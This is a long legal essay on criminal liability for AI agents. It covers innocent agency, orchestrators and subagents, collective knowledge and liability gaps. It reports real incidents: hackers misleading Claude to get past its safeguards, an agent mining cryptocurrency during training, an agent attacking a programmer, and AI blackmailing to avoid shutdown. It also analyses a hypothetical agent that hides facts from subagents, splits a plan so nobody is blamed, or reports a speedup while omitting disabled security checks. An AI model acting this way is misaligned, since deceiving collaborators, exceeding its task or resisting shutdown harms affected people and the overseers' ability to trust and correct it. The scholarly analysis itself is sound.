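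In another example, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. Whether he is guilty depends on the state of mind the law requires. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and judges at the International Criminal Court have required a high degree of certainty about the result. The general might escape conviction under the Rome Statute, but he would have the same defence if he had fired an unreliable missile.

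Coco also considers a case where a data analyst hid the weapon's errors and an engineer overrode its safeguards, both deliberately working with the general. Whether or not the AI is a person, they could be joint perpetrators if they shared a plan that was virtually certain to lead to the crime and each made an essential contribution.

### Can an AI have a guilty mind?

Hallevy's direct liability model requires an AI to have the fault element of the offence. Whether an AI can have it depends partly on what a fault element is. On a functional view, a system intends a result if it has the result as a goal, chooses steps that it predicts will achieve it, and tries other steps when those fail. Some AI agents do this. Courts can't observe a human defendant's intention directly either, so they usually infer it from what the person did and said.

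The functional view captures a real difference. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian because its brakes fail, and an autonomous weapon tracks down and kills the person it was told to find. Both machines may feel nothing, but someone trying to prevent more deaths would need to know which one was aiming to kill.

Coco argues that this is not enough for guilt. Criminal law presumes that offenders are aware of what they are doing and can experience punishment, and he doesn't think AI systems, as people usually understand them, have these capacities. He describes rejecting criminal responsibility for AI as the dominant position in international law. The functional view doesn't really answer his objection, because it explains how a harm came about without showing that anyone deserves punishment for it.

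A prosecutor would also have to prove the AI's state of mind to the criminal standard, but Bar News points out that it can be difficult or impossible to work out how a system trained on huge amounts of data reached a decision.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take the idea of a guilty AI more seriously than Coco does. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace as part of an art project. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a Swiss gallery displayed. In 2015, the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

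That case is fairly simple because a court could hold the people behind the program responsible. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a Random Shopper that buys necessities for college dormitories and gradually learns to count more things as necessities. One day it buys Ecstasy, a purchase its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch call cases like this "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does what would be a crime for a person but no identifiable human is criminally at fault.

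They think that the requirement of a guilty mind doesn't rule out punishing the AI. The law already attributes employees' guilt to companies, and it punishes some offences without proof of fault. A court might also treat the AI's own states as something like intention or knowledge. Punishment could deter future harms and express condemnation of what happened.

Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that punishing AI isn't justified. It would require radical legal changes, might hurt innocent people connected to the AI, and could lead to AI systems gaining rights nobody intended. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and wider civil liability so that somebody pays for the harm.

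The comparison with companies is also weaker than Hallevy suggests. A company has money that a court can take, and the people who run it can change its behavior to avoid another fine. An AI system usually owns nothing, and its developers can retrain it after it causes harm without a trial.

### Deceiving an AI

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used the company's AI model Claude against about thirty targets around the world and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did most of the work with little human direction, and the hackers got past its safeguards partly by misleading it about the work's purpose.

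If Claude had been a human employee, the hackers would have been trying to make that employee an innocent agent, and a court would have had to ask how much the employee had guessed, as with Ada's copy in version 3. Because the law regards Claude as software, the court can skip that question. The hackers used a tool to break into the systems themselves, and their guilt doesn't depend on whether Claude believed them.

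Still, people don't usually have to lie to a tool to use it. If someone tells an AI a false story because it would refuse an honest request, the lie is good evidence of what that person knew and intended.

The lie may also help the developer. Krook suggests the developer could argue that a user who deliberately defeated its safeguards broke the chain of causation between the developer and the crime. This resembles Kadish's point about free and informed choices. Krook would allow the defence only when the user's attempt was sophisticated, so that a company couldn't benefit from weak safeguards.

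### When humans are the innocent agents

Krook's main argument reverses the roles in Hallevy's perpetration-via-another model, in which a guilty human uses an innocent AI. He imagines an AI that divides a crime among innocent "taskers", people it hires through online platforms for casual work. In one of his examples, each tasker runs one legal errand, but the errands together amount to preparation for a terrorist attack.

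A site called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for physical jobs. Krook quotes an agent's advertisement for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona. He thinks the site shows that such arrangements are possible, although some users have called it a scam.

The taskers may be as innocent as Saunders's wife was when she passed on the apple. In the poisoning cases, the court could convict the person who had set the innocent agent to work. If an AI made the plan on its own, there are innocent agents but no principal to convict, because the AI can't be one. The judge feared this result in 1633.

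Krook relies on *Cogan and Leak* to show that the person who arranges an offence can be guilty even if the one who carries it out is not. After a jury convicted Cogan, the Court of Appeal cleared him but upheld Leak's conviction as an accessory. Krook wrongly says that prosecutors didn't charge Cogan and that the court found Leak guilty as the principal. The case still supports Krook's point about the taskers, but it doesn't help with an AI that acts on its own initiative, because Leak was a person whom a court could convict.

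The gap in liability is smaller if the human knows about the crime. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook argues that a human who had said the same things as the chatbot would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The courts could not convict anyone as an accessory in the chatbot's place, but they could still convict Chail, who was sentenced in 2023.

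### Who answers in Krook's five scenarios

Krook asks whether the user, the AI, its developer and the taskers would be liable under English law in each of five scenarios. He thinks the AI would never be liable. The table gives his answers for the other parties.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Taskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent told to make money starts a pyramid scheme | No | No | If they knew |
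| A user has an agent organise a crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | If they knew or were wilfully blind |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Several users instruct an agent together | Depends on intent | Unlikely | If they knew or were wilfully blind |
| A network of agents divides up the crime | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each party in each scenario. The party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten and isn't liable in nine. But in five of those nine, the party is the AI itself. The law has a gap only if every party in the same scenario escapes liability, because a crime can still be punished when some of the people connected with it are innocent.

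In the pyramid scheme example, the user asked an agent to "make me lots of money" and is shocked to find that it has hired people to set up a company and hold weekly meetings. If those people saw nothing wrong, perhaps nobody is guilty. Krook mentions real agents that have done things nobody asked for. One, built by Alibaba, started mining cryptocurrency during its training. Another published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

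Even here the gap is narrower than Krook suggests. A user who knew that the agent might break the law could be guilty of a crime that requires only recklessness. A user who discovers the scheme and lets it continue might have a duty to act under *Miller*, although a court would have to decide whether that duty, which arose from a fire, extends to fraud. A user who knowingly keeps running the scheme would be easier to convict.

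In the hidden-user scenario, a user who planned the crime is guilty even if the police can't find them. If the police can't tell whether the user intended the crime or the agent went beyond its instructions, they lack evidence. This is a serious problem, but changing the definition of a principal wouldn't solve it.

Krook thinks a user who orders a crime is liable as an accessory or a conspirator even if taskers carry it out. Those labels are right if the taskers knew about the crime. If none of them knew, the user has no guilty principal to assist and has made no agreement with another person to commit a crime. The user is then a principal who used the AI as a tool and the taskers as innocent agents.

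Krook also asks what happens if the agent commits a more serious crime than the user wanted. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), which held that someone who joined in one crime could be guilty of another if they foresaw that an accomplice might commit it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), so an accessory must now intend to encourage or assist the crime. Foresight is evidence of that intention but not a substitute for it.

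Both versions of the rule concern a crime committed by another person, so neither fits a user working alone with an AI. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to copy a company's files, and the agent also destroys them. Whether the user is guilty of the destruction depends on the fault element for that crime. A user who foresaw the risk and unreasonably took it can be guilty if recklessness is enough, but foreseeing a possibility is not enough if the crime requires intention.

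When several users share an agent, Krook would generally hold each responsible only for the part they knew about. He also thinks they should answer for further crimes they could foresee from the others. After *Jogee*, that goes too far if it makes foresight alone enough. In the network scenario, separate branches may know as little about each other as terrorist cells do. A user who set up the network to commit a crime is guilty. If nobody intended or foresaw the crime, Krook sees the same gap as in the pyramid scheme.

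### Closing the gap

Krook rejects a rule that a human must approve everything an AI agent does, because agents make too many decisions for this to be practical. He proposes making it an offence for users to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, though he recognises that this might also apply to researchers who test them. He would also make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove fault.

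One of his models is the Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does, even without negligence. That Act is about compensation, though. It may be fair to make the owner of an escaped tiger pay for the damage, and the same could be true of an AI's user, but sending someone to prison needs more justification.

Krook suggests looking for a developer company's state of mind in its systems and policies, as Australian courts have begun to do with companies. A company that released an agent without proper testing could then be reckless even if none of its directors expected a crime. He would add strict liability for risks to society as a whole. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* favours regulation too, after discussing new offences of creating a danger, which would let a court punish the unsafe release of an AI without deciding whether the company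 had committed the AI's later crime.

Krook's proposal for taskers is harder to defend. He expects them to acquire a duty to make reasonable checks, for example before accepting a huge transfer of money for an AI. That is sensible, and some taskers who don't check may already be wilfully blind. But he also proposes strict liability for taskers where the risk is common knowledge. This could convict an innocent agent who suspected nothing and did nothing unreasonable.

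Krook decides against punishing the AI itself, partly because it is so easy to copy. If a court punished one instance, the user could open a new chat and start again. If it punished every instance of the model, it would punish some that had nothing to do with the crime. The same objection applies to punishing the early copy of Ada, which shares her character but had no part in her plan.

Krook sees more promise in the "algorithmic corporation", an idea from Arbel, Salib and Goldstein. It would group a user's agents under one legal entity, with an identifiable human behind it and money of its own. A court could fine the entity without deciding which copy had acted, and making another copy wouldn't protect the money. Krook thinks this would still leave gaps, so he would keep the user's own liability as well.

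## When an AI gives a subagent only part of the picture, who has acted?

If an AI agent hires an unsuspecting person to carry out part of a crime, a court can ask that person what they knew, but there may be nobody to ask if the agent starts another AI agent instead. Suppose Ben asks Ada, an AI agent, to free some space on his company's server. Ada learns from an email that a large folder belongs to another department, which still needs it. She then starts a subagent and tells it to delete the folder, but doesn't mention the email, and the subagent deletes it.

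This resembles version 1 of the archive case, although Ada has not lied and Ben has not asked for anything wrong. It also resembles many harmless cases, because an orchestrator leaves some information out of nearly every task it delegates.

### What a subagent starts with

In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent doesn't inherit the main agent's conversation. It works mainly from a message in which the main agent describes the task. According to Anthropic, it usually also receives the project's general instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code, and the person who set up the subagent may have attached reference material. It doesn't receive the notes the main agent kept from earlier sessions.

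Most of what a subagent knows about its task therefore comes from one message, which the main agent writes. Users can ask for a particular subagent by name, but the main agent still decides how to describe the task. Ben didn't choose to leave out the email, and he had little reason to check whether Ada had mentioned it.

The usual reasons for leaving things out are cost and focus. A search through a log may produce thousands of lines that the main agent will never need again, so a subagent reads them and returns a summary. Anthropic also recommends sending some tasks to cheaper models and giving each subagent only the tools it needs, partly for security. Two built-in subagents, used for searching and planning, start without the project's general instructions to make them faster and cheaper. Privacy can be an equally good reason, though Anthropic's list of benefits doesn't include it. For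 example, a subagent that adds up a hospital's invoices doesn't need the patients' diagnoses.

An honest omission can still do harm. Some subagents start without the project's instructions, so Anthropic tells users to repeat any rule the subagent needs, such as "ignore this directory", when they ask for the task. If a user forgets, the subagent may break a rule it never received. Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default up to five layers deep in July 2026 and three in a later version of the documentation. With three layers, a warning may have to pass through three summaries before it reaches the subagent that acts.

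Cost is a weaker excuse when an orchestrator sends a fresh subagent without background that obviously matters. Anthropic says that a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background, because the fork inherits the whole conversation and can reuse processing already done for the main agent. Sometimes it is better not to delegate at all, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) covers when to use fewer subagents and return their work to the main agent.

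Information can also be lost when a subagent reports back. ClickHouse's *Subagents* describes a similar feature in the database company's product, where an agent can start copies of itself but sees only their final answers. A subagent asked to speed up a website might switch off the site's security checks and report only that the site is now faster. If Ada then told customers that the site was safe, she would be the one who didn't know that the checks were off.

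Claude Code keeps a transcript of each subagent's work for 30 days by default. During that time, an investigator could read exactly what Ada told the subagent and compare it with what she had read beforehand, which is better evidence than the courts had when they tried the poisoners.

### The five conditions

The test for innocent agency can show what Ada would be guilty of if she were a person. As before, assume that destroying someone else's files without consent is a crime that requires intention or recklessness.

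1. **The subagent's conduct supplies the physical elements.** It deleted the folder, and the other department had not agreed. Ada only wrote a message, but a sender doesn't have to do more than that.

2. **The subagent is not guilty of the crime.** As software, it can't be. Even if it could, it didn't know that anyone needed the folder, and an instruction to delete a folder isn't alarming in itself. If it had looked inside and found files that somebody had edited that morning, it would be more like the suspicious copy in version 3.

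3. **Ada brought the deletion about, and no one made a free and informed choice in between.** The subagent acted on her message. Ben could have come between them, because Claude Code passes a subagent's requests for permission to the user. If he knew about the email and approved the deletion, he made an informed choice. If he saw only the name of the folder and trusted Ada, he knew no more than the subagent did.

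4. **Ada has the fault element.** This is the difficult condition. It depends on what she knew when she wrote the message, and on whether an AI can intend a result or knowingly take a risk.

5. **Ada would have been guilty if she had deleted the folder herself.** If she could be guilty of anything, she would have been guilty of this. The crime consists of producing a result, so it doesn't matter which of them ran the command.

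### Which system knew about the email?

The email was in Ada's context but not the subagent's, and the model didn't learn about it in training. So even if Ada and the subagent run on the same model, saying that the model knew about the email and deleted the folder anyway would be as unfair as pooling the knowledge of two Adas who have had no contact.

Ada may no longer have the fact herself. When a long session fills an agent's context, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. If Ada read the email on Monday and the summary left it out, she was as ignorant as the subagent when she wrote the message on Tuesday. She would then resemble the trimmed copy, except that nobody removed the fact in order to get the folder deleted. To find out what she knew, an investigator would have to look at her context when she wrote to the subagent, not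 at everything she had ever read.

### Does an orchestrator intend anything?

The functional view of intention requires Ada to have goals that guide what she does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give reasons to think that AI agents have such goals. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and they add goals of their own as they pursue a task as they understand it. Those goals come from a mixture of training, instructions and stored memories that nobody fully controls. Arbel and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.

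If this is right, it makes sense to ask why Ada left out the email. Perhaps she would have written the same message whatever the email had said, in which case the omission wasn't part of a plan. Or perhaps she would have mentioned the email if she hadn't expected the subagent to refuse. In that case, she left it out to get the folder deleted, as the mother in *Michael* kept the truth about the laudanum from the nurse.

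Several legal scholars reject this way of talking. Arbel and colleagues quote Ryan Calo, who wrote in 2015 that little is gained "by pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent". Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin titled their 2024 article *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Calo wrote before agents like Ada existed, so his remark applies less to them than to the robots of the time.

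A better objection concerns evidence. A message about a task is a summary that leaves out most of what the writer knows, so we can't tell from the message alone whether Ada withheld a fact on purpose or didn't think it important. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so if Ada wrote the message again, she might mention the email. It would be odd to call the omission a decision if it resulted from chance.

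With an AI, though, an investigator may be able to check by experiment, which no court can do with a human defendant. An investigator who had kept Ada's full context could run her from the same point a hundred times, then a hundred more with the email changed to say that nobody needs the folder. Suppose she passed on the real email in only 5 of the first hundred runs, but the harmless version in 90 of the second hundred. Neither chance nor a habit of writing short messages would explain the difference.

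The result might still fit more than one description of her state of mind. The table compares each of four possible records with its closest human equivalent.

| What the record shows | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ada never opened the email | Honest ignorance |
| She opened it, then wrote a short message that left out nearly all the background | Carelessness |
| She noted that the folder might still be in use, and sent the message anyway | Recklessness |
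| She mentioned the email at first, then removed it when a subagent refused | Intention |

Only the last two would satisfy the fourth condition, and the third is probably the easier to establish. An investigator would have to show only that Ada had registered the risk and gone ahead, not why she left the email out.

None of this answers Coco's objection that guilt requires awareness and a capacity to experience punishment. Arbel and colleagues don't try to answer it, because they want the law to give AI agents incentives. This only requires that agents change their behaviour when a penalty gets in the way of their goals, and they say their argument doesn't depend on consciousness. That may be a reason to penalise Ada, but it doesn't show that she deserves it. Functional intention is enough to trace the wrong to Ada rather than the subagent, but whether it makes her blameworthy depends on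 unsettled questions about AI minds.

### If Ada can't be to blame

If the law treats Ada as a tool, it must treat the subagent as one too, and Ben has used two tools. His guilt then depends on what he knew. If he had read the email himself and asked Ada to free some space in the hope that she would delete the folder, he is guilty as a principal, and the subagent's ignorance makes no difference. If he knew nothing about the folder, he has committed no crime.

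Ben may also have been reckless. Claude Code lets users switch off most requests for permission, and a subagent then works without them too. If Ben switched them off knowing that Ada had deleted other people's files before, he took a risk he could easily have avoided. If she had never done so, a court would probably find he was careless at most.

The developer designed the system to replace the full conversation with a summary, and it could have foreseen that summaries would sometimes omit important facts. But it can point to good reasons for the design and to its safeguards. In one of Claude Code's modes, for example, an automatic classifier checks what a subagent does and reviews its work before the main agent receives the report. A developer that took no such precautions might be negligent. Negligence isn't enough for a crime that requires intention or recklessness, so the other department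 would do better to sue for its losses than to wait for a prosecution.

In many cases this outcome is acceptable. If a human assistant forgot to pass on the email and a colleague deleted the folder, nobody would be guilty of a crime either. Having no one to prosecute is more troubling in the last row of the table, where Ada did what would be a serious wrong for a person and Ben had no idea. Andreas Matthias called such cases a "responsibility gap" in 2004, as Krook recounts, because the maker of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do.

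Arbel and colleagues think the law will often fail at an earlier stage, because courts won't be able to tell which AI did what. They imagine someone in 2030 who taps "Yes" when Claude offers to improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and works with AI systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap AI agents that examined the routers no longer exist. An AI that identified itself as a version of Claude approved the connection, but nobody can trace that AI. If the user's software had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, no record would remain of what each copy had been told.

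They divide the task into "thin" identification, which connects each AI's act to a human being, and "thick" identification, which separates AI agents from one another according to their goals. Ben's liability depends on thin identification. Thick identification would determine whether Ada and the subagent are two actors or one. If they were one, there would be no innocent agent, because the same actor would have read the email and deleted the folder. But there is good reason to count them as two, since the subagent only wanted to complete a routine task and might have refused if it had known more.

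In the "algorithmic corporation" they propose, a managing agent could give its subagents narrow permissions to act for the corporation, each backed by a digital certificate. If a subagent harmed somebody, the corporation would lose money its managers needed for their own goals, so the managers would have a reason to check what subagents do and, presumably, to pass on emails like the one Ada read. The proposal is a promising way to pay for harm, since nobody would have to prove what Ada intended. But it relies on a prediction that badly run corporations will lose their money and disappear, which may not happen if the harm is profitable and rarely comes to light.

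### What missing context reveals to the recipient

The subagent knew it hadn't received all the information. Whether that should have made it suspicious depends on how often honest orchestrators leave information out.

Suppose that 1% of tasks contribute to a wrong, and that orchestrators withhold context in 90% of those tasks. The table follows 10,000 tasks in two scenarios. In the first, orchestrators rarely withhold context in honest tasks, and in the second they usually do. All the figures are invented.

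| Out of 10,000 tasks | Withheld in 5% of honest tasks | Withheld in 80% of honest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful tasks with context withheld | 90 | 90 |
| Honest tasks with context withheld | 495 | 7,920 |
| Chance that a task with context withheld is wrongful | about 15% | about 1.1% |

In the first world, context is withheld from 585 tasks, 90 of them wrongful, so the chance that a task with missing context is wrongful is 90/585, or about 15%. In the second, it is 90/8,010, or about 1.1%. Before the recipient noticed that anything was missing, the chance was 1% in both worlds. Missing context is therefore strong evidence of a wrongful task in the first world and almost no evidence in the second. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often context is missing from wrongful tasks than from honest ones, which is 18 times as often in the first world and only 1.125 times as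 often in the second.

Today's subagents are in something like the second world. A subagent that treated every gap in its information as a sign of a crime would refuse nearly all its work and nearly always be wrong.

But some omissions are more suspicious than others. An honest orchestrator has good reason to leave out last week's log files, but less reason to leave out who owns a folder it wants deleted, especially if it otherwise describes the folder in detail. For that one fact, the 5% figure may be closer to the truth than the 80% figure.

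A small risk can also be worth checking. Suppose asking about the folder takes one minute and replacing its contents would take a thousand minutes of work. With a 1.1% chance of that loss, going ahead without asking loses about eleven minutes on average, so if an answer would prevent the loss, the subagent should ask. For the same reason, a person who runs a small risk can be reckless if the harm would be serious and checking would have been easy.

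Asking questions may be harder for a subagent than for a person. In Claude Code, subagents don't have the tool that lets the main agent question the user. A subagent can stop and explain the problem in its report, and some can message the main agent. If the main agent is hiding something, its answer may be worthless, but the subagent would still protect the other department by refusing to delete the folder.

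### Why a trimmed copy should worry more

A subagent starts with almost no context, and the orchestrator chooses what to add for its task, so something can be left out through haste. A copy of Ada's mind normally starts with all her memories, so it would lack one afternoon only if someone had deliberately removed it.

The trimmed copy is therefore probably in the first world, where honest people rarely withhold context. It may also have reason to start above 1%, since it remembers the quarrel with the rival and knows what Ada is like when she is angry. If it put the chance of a wrong at 10% before noticing the gap, the same rates of withholding would raise that to about 67%.

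People could have innocent reasons to trim a copy's memory. Ada might have removed a confidential conversation, or an abandoned plan she was ashamed of. The copy should consider such reasons, and as a copy of Ada, it can test them by asking what it would want to hide from a copy of itself. If it can't think of an innocent reason for Ada to remove that afternoon, it should ask the rival before erasing the archive.

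All this assumes that the copy can tell something is missing. If Ada removed the afternoon so neatly that the copy notices no gap in its memory, it has nothing to be suspicious about. A fork in an AI system is in a similar position, because it normally inherits the entire conversation. If it noticed that one exchange was missing, it would have more reason to wonder than an ordinary subagent that had never received any of the conversation.

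### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Claude takes instructions from operators, the businesses and individuals who build products with it, and from users, the people who talk to it in those products. Under a short passage on subagents, an instance of Claude that directs other instances acts as their operator or user.

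A subagent should therefore treat instructions from an orchestrator much as it would those from a human operator or user. The document compares an operator to a manager whom an employee trusts, but not unconditionally. Claude may follow an operator's unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. In one example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers might take a remark about a storm as official advice about delays. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt to instructions that could do more harm, and it should refuse some instructions whatever the explanation.

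This fits the calculation well. Instructions normally come without reasons, and their absence proves little, but the recipient should want more context before it does something dangerous. Deleting a folder on a company's server is probably somewhere between routine and dangerous, since companies delete folders every day but some deletions are permanent.

The passage is clearer about how subagents should treat an orchestrator than about how an orchestrator should treat them. But Anthropic says Claude should apply the same core values when dealing with other AI systems as with people in the same roles, and honesty is a prominent one. This suggests that an orchestrator shouldn't trick a subagent into doing harm. Leaving out irrelevant details isn't dishonest. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on such settings later, and it acknowledges that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match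 the document.

Both the constitution and Claude Code also limit the authority that messages between agents carry. Under the constitution, an orchestrator should treat what a subagent returns as information, not as commands. Claude Code adds a notice to each subagent's report saying that any claim of approval in it carries no authority from the user. In the other direction, a subagent accepts directions from the agent that started it but stays within its own permissions, and a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's consent. These limits make it harder for Ada to use a second agent to obtain permission that Ben never gave. They wouldn't have prevented the folder's deletion if Ben had already allowed deletions.

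OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI (2025) recognises in the October 2025 version that an assistant can cause harm just by following instructions. The assistant should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI also wants it to limit side effects, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make decisions.

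That last duty is useful in Ben's case. If Ada had told him about the email before acting, he could have stopped the deletion, and he could no longer have said that he didn't know. These passages from the Model Spec concern what an assistant owes the people it works for, so Ada could satisfy them by informing Ben even if she told the subagent nothing, and that would have been enough to protect the folder.

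### Agents that share what they know

A group of agents can also have full context. Suppose Ada starts a hundred subagents to clear the server, and they can all read and write to one shared file. One finds the email about the folder and posts it in the file, with a note that deleting the folder anyway would be the quickest way to finish. Sixty subagents then help delete the folder.

If the subagents were people, those of the sixty who had read the note would look more like joint offenders than innocent agents. Nobody had to deceive them or give each one a harmless-looking piece of the plan. They could read what others had found and add to it. A person who learns about a burglary from a noticeboard and joins in can't claim that somebody else used him as a tool.

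Taking part doesn't prove that a subagent knew, though. Some of the sixty may have seen only a technical question and answered it without understanding what it was for, and those would be closer to innocent agents. Some of the forty that didn't join in may have posted information that helped the others. A person who did the same might be an accessory if they knew what the information was for, but someone who only read about the plan normally wouldn't be guilty of anything.

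The subagents may have acted only to finish the task quickly. In a human case that motive would not be a defence, because a removal man who dumps someone's furniture has still dumped it, even if he only wanted to get home early.

Ada's position would change too. When she sent a single subagent, only she could be the principal, because the subagent knew nothing about the email. The subagents that had read the note made an informed choice, so if Ada had encouraged them, she would be an accessory to what they did.

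## Can splitting the plan or deleting the original leave nobody to blame?

Subagents that can all read the same note have little excuse. Someone who wanted to leave nobody to blame would keep each subagent from knowing what the others were doing. Ada does this in version 4, where four copies each take one harmless-looking step towards erasing the archive. In version 5, Ada sends a single copy and is then deleted herself.

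### A plan that one mind divided

If Ada designed the steps, version 4 is just version 1 with more copies. Together the copies carry out the physical elements of the crime, and only Ada has the fault element. As in Lanham's example of the forced witness, a longer chain of innocent agents doesn't protect the person who started it from blame. Krook imagines an AI doing the same thing by hiring people to run harmless errands.

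Splitting the plan may even help convict Ada. To keep every copy from guessing the purpose, she has to work out which facts would reveal it and which copies must not have them. A court that found all four sets of instructions could see that she had thought through the whole crime. Splitting the plan may still help her escape notice, because four entries in four logs look like routine maintenance.

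Ada's position would change if one of the copies figured out the plan. Suppose the third copy noticed what the first two had done, understood why, and marked the files as expired anyway. It would then be a principal acting through the fourth copy, which ran the clean-up without knowing about the plan. On the strict common-law rule, Ada would be an accessory.

### When nobody had the plan

Now suppose that Ada planned nothing. Her four copies run the office that stores the archive, and each acts for an ordinary reason. The first lists the backups for an insurer, the second shortens the storage period to save money, the third marks the files as expired because nobody renewed a form, and the fourth runs the usual Friday clean-up. One of them has seen a message showing that the rival still uses the archive, but it doesn't know that the files are about to be deleted. Innocent agency can't make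 anyone guilty here, because it requires a guilty sender.

That is usually the right result. Four people who cause an accident between them haven't committed a crime that requires intention or recklessness, and the rival can sue any of them who was careless.

Copies that all share Ada's grudge are harder to judge. Each can guess what the others will do, because it would do the same, so they might coordinate a crime without discussing it, which strangers could rarely do. The second copy shortens the storage period, hoping another will notice the opportunity and take the next step. Prosecutors might fail to prove a conspiracy, because that requires an agreement. Still, a copy that acts in order to get the archive destroyed has the fault element on its own, and if the copy that runs the clean-up knows nothing, the others have used it as an innocent agent.

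### What a bank knows

Companies often divide work and knowledge among their employees, and American courts have sometimes responded by adding together what those employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer named James McDonough made thirty-one withdrawals above that limit. Each time, he gave one teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each and took the cash in a lump sum. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted at trial, but the jury convicted the bank.

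The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew at work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would punish it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

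To convict the bank, the jury had to find not only knowledge but also that the bank had acted wilfully, either because an employee had or because the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers, Patricia Murphy, had once deliberately failed to report a withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer". Murphy was one of those acquitted, so the jury may have relied on the bank's indifference, but the verdict doesn't show whether it did.

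Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that collective knowledge has had little practical effect. They work at a law firm and say corporate defendants would welcome limits on it, but the cases they cite support their argument. In their main example, one employee certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. If a court adds up what the two employees know, the company knew its statement was false, even though neither employee lied.

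Courts have mostly refused to go further and combine employees' intentions. In a 1990 case about LBS Bank, a court accepted that a company has the combined knowledge of its employees but denied that specific intent can be combined. In 2010, a federal appeals court hearing a civil fraud claim rejected attempts to prove a guilty mind from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by different officials. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with violating pipeline safety rules, they told the grand jury to consider the actions of all its employees. The judge let the charges stand in 2015, but told the trial jury in 2016 that it could find that the company acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In 2025, senior Justice Department officials said they wanted to focus on individuals' misconduct rather than on knowledge spread across a company.

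The courts have good reason to treat intention differently from knowledge. A company can assemble facts from several departments, and it may be at fault for not doing so. But combining four people's innocent purposes doesn't produce a guilty one.

Managers could also deliberately divide staff into units so that nobody ever had full knowledge of the company's illegal acts, as *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, in the University of Chicago Law Review, explains. The article describes this as the exact fact pattern of the Bank of New England case, but the court called the bank's structure "common to all large corporations" and didn't find that anyone designed it to hide a crime. A manager who did design a structure to hide a crime would be in Ada's position in version 4, and prosecutors could rely on what the manager knew. Nyquist and colleagues add that courts are reluctant to let a company protect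 itself by deliberately dividing knowledge among its staff.

### Adding up what copies know

A court that fines a bank takes money from an organisation that had a duty to report and could have trained its tellers. Ada's four copies don't form such an organisation, so a court that added up their knowledge would have to punish them one by one, each for facts it didn't know. Their shared past doesn't make this fairer, because they learned the important facts after they separated.

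But the copies could form an organisation. Suppose they have a joint bank account and a legal duty to keep the archive safe. They could easily have kept a shared list of the files clients still used, but they ignored several warnings that they needed one. Fining the organisation would then be reasonable, even if no copy knew enough to be guilty. Nyquist and colleagues describe a narrow group of similar cases in which courts have relied on collective knowledge to find wilfulness. In those cases, the company had a specific legal duty, the law counted reckless disregard or plain indifference as wilful, and the facts suggested more than an honest mistake.

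If the copies had agreed not to share what they knew because they suspected what they would find, each might be wilfully blind, so a court wouldn't need to combine their knowledge.

### Hiding behind a process

Someone can also use a process to avoid answering for a harm they never planned. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) calls this "agency laundering", which means obscuring one's moral responsibility by having a technology or process take some action and letting it keep others from demanding an account of the bad results. Its examples include Facebook's automated advertising suggestions, Uber's interface for drivers, and software that evaluates teachers or predicts reoffending.

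Suppose a school dismisses a teacher because of a low score from a program that nobody at the school can explain. The school chose to use the program and act on the score, so it is still responsible for the dismissal. But when the teacher asks for reasons, the staff point to the score.

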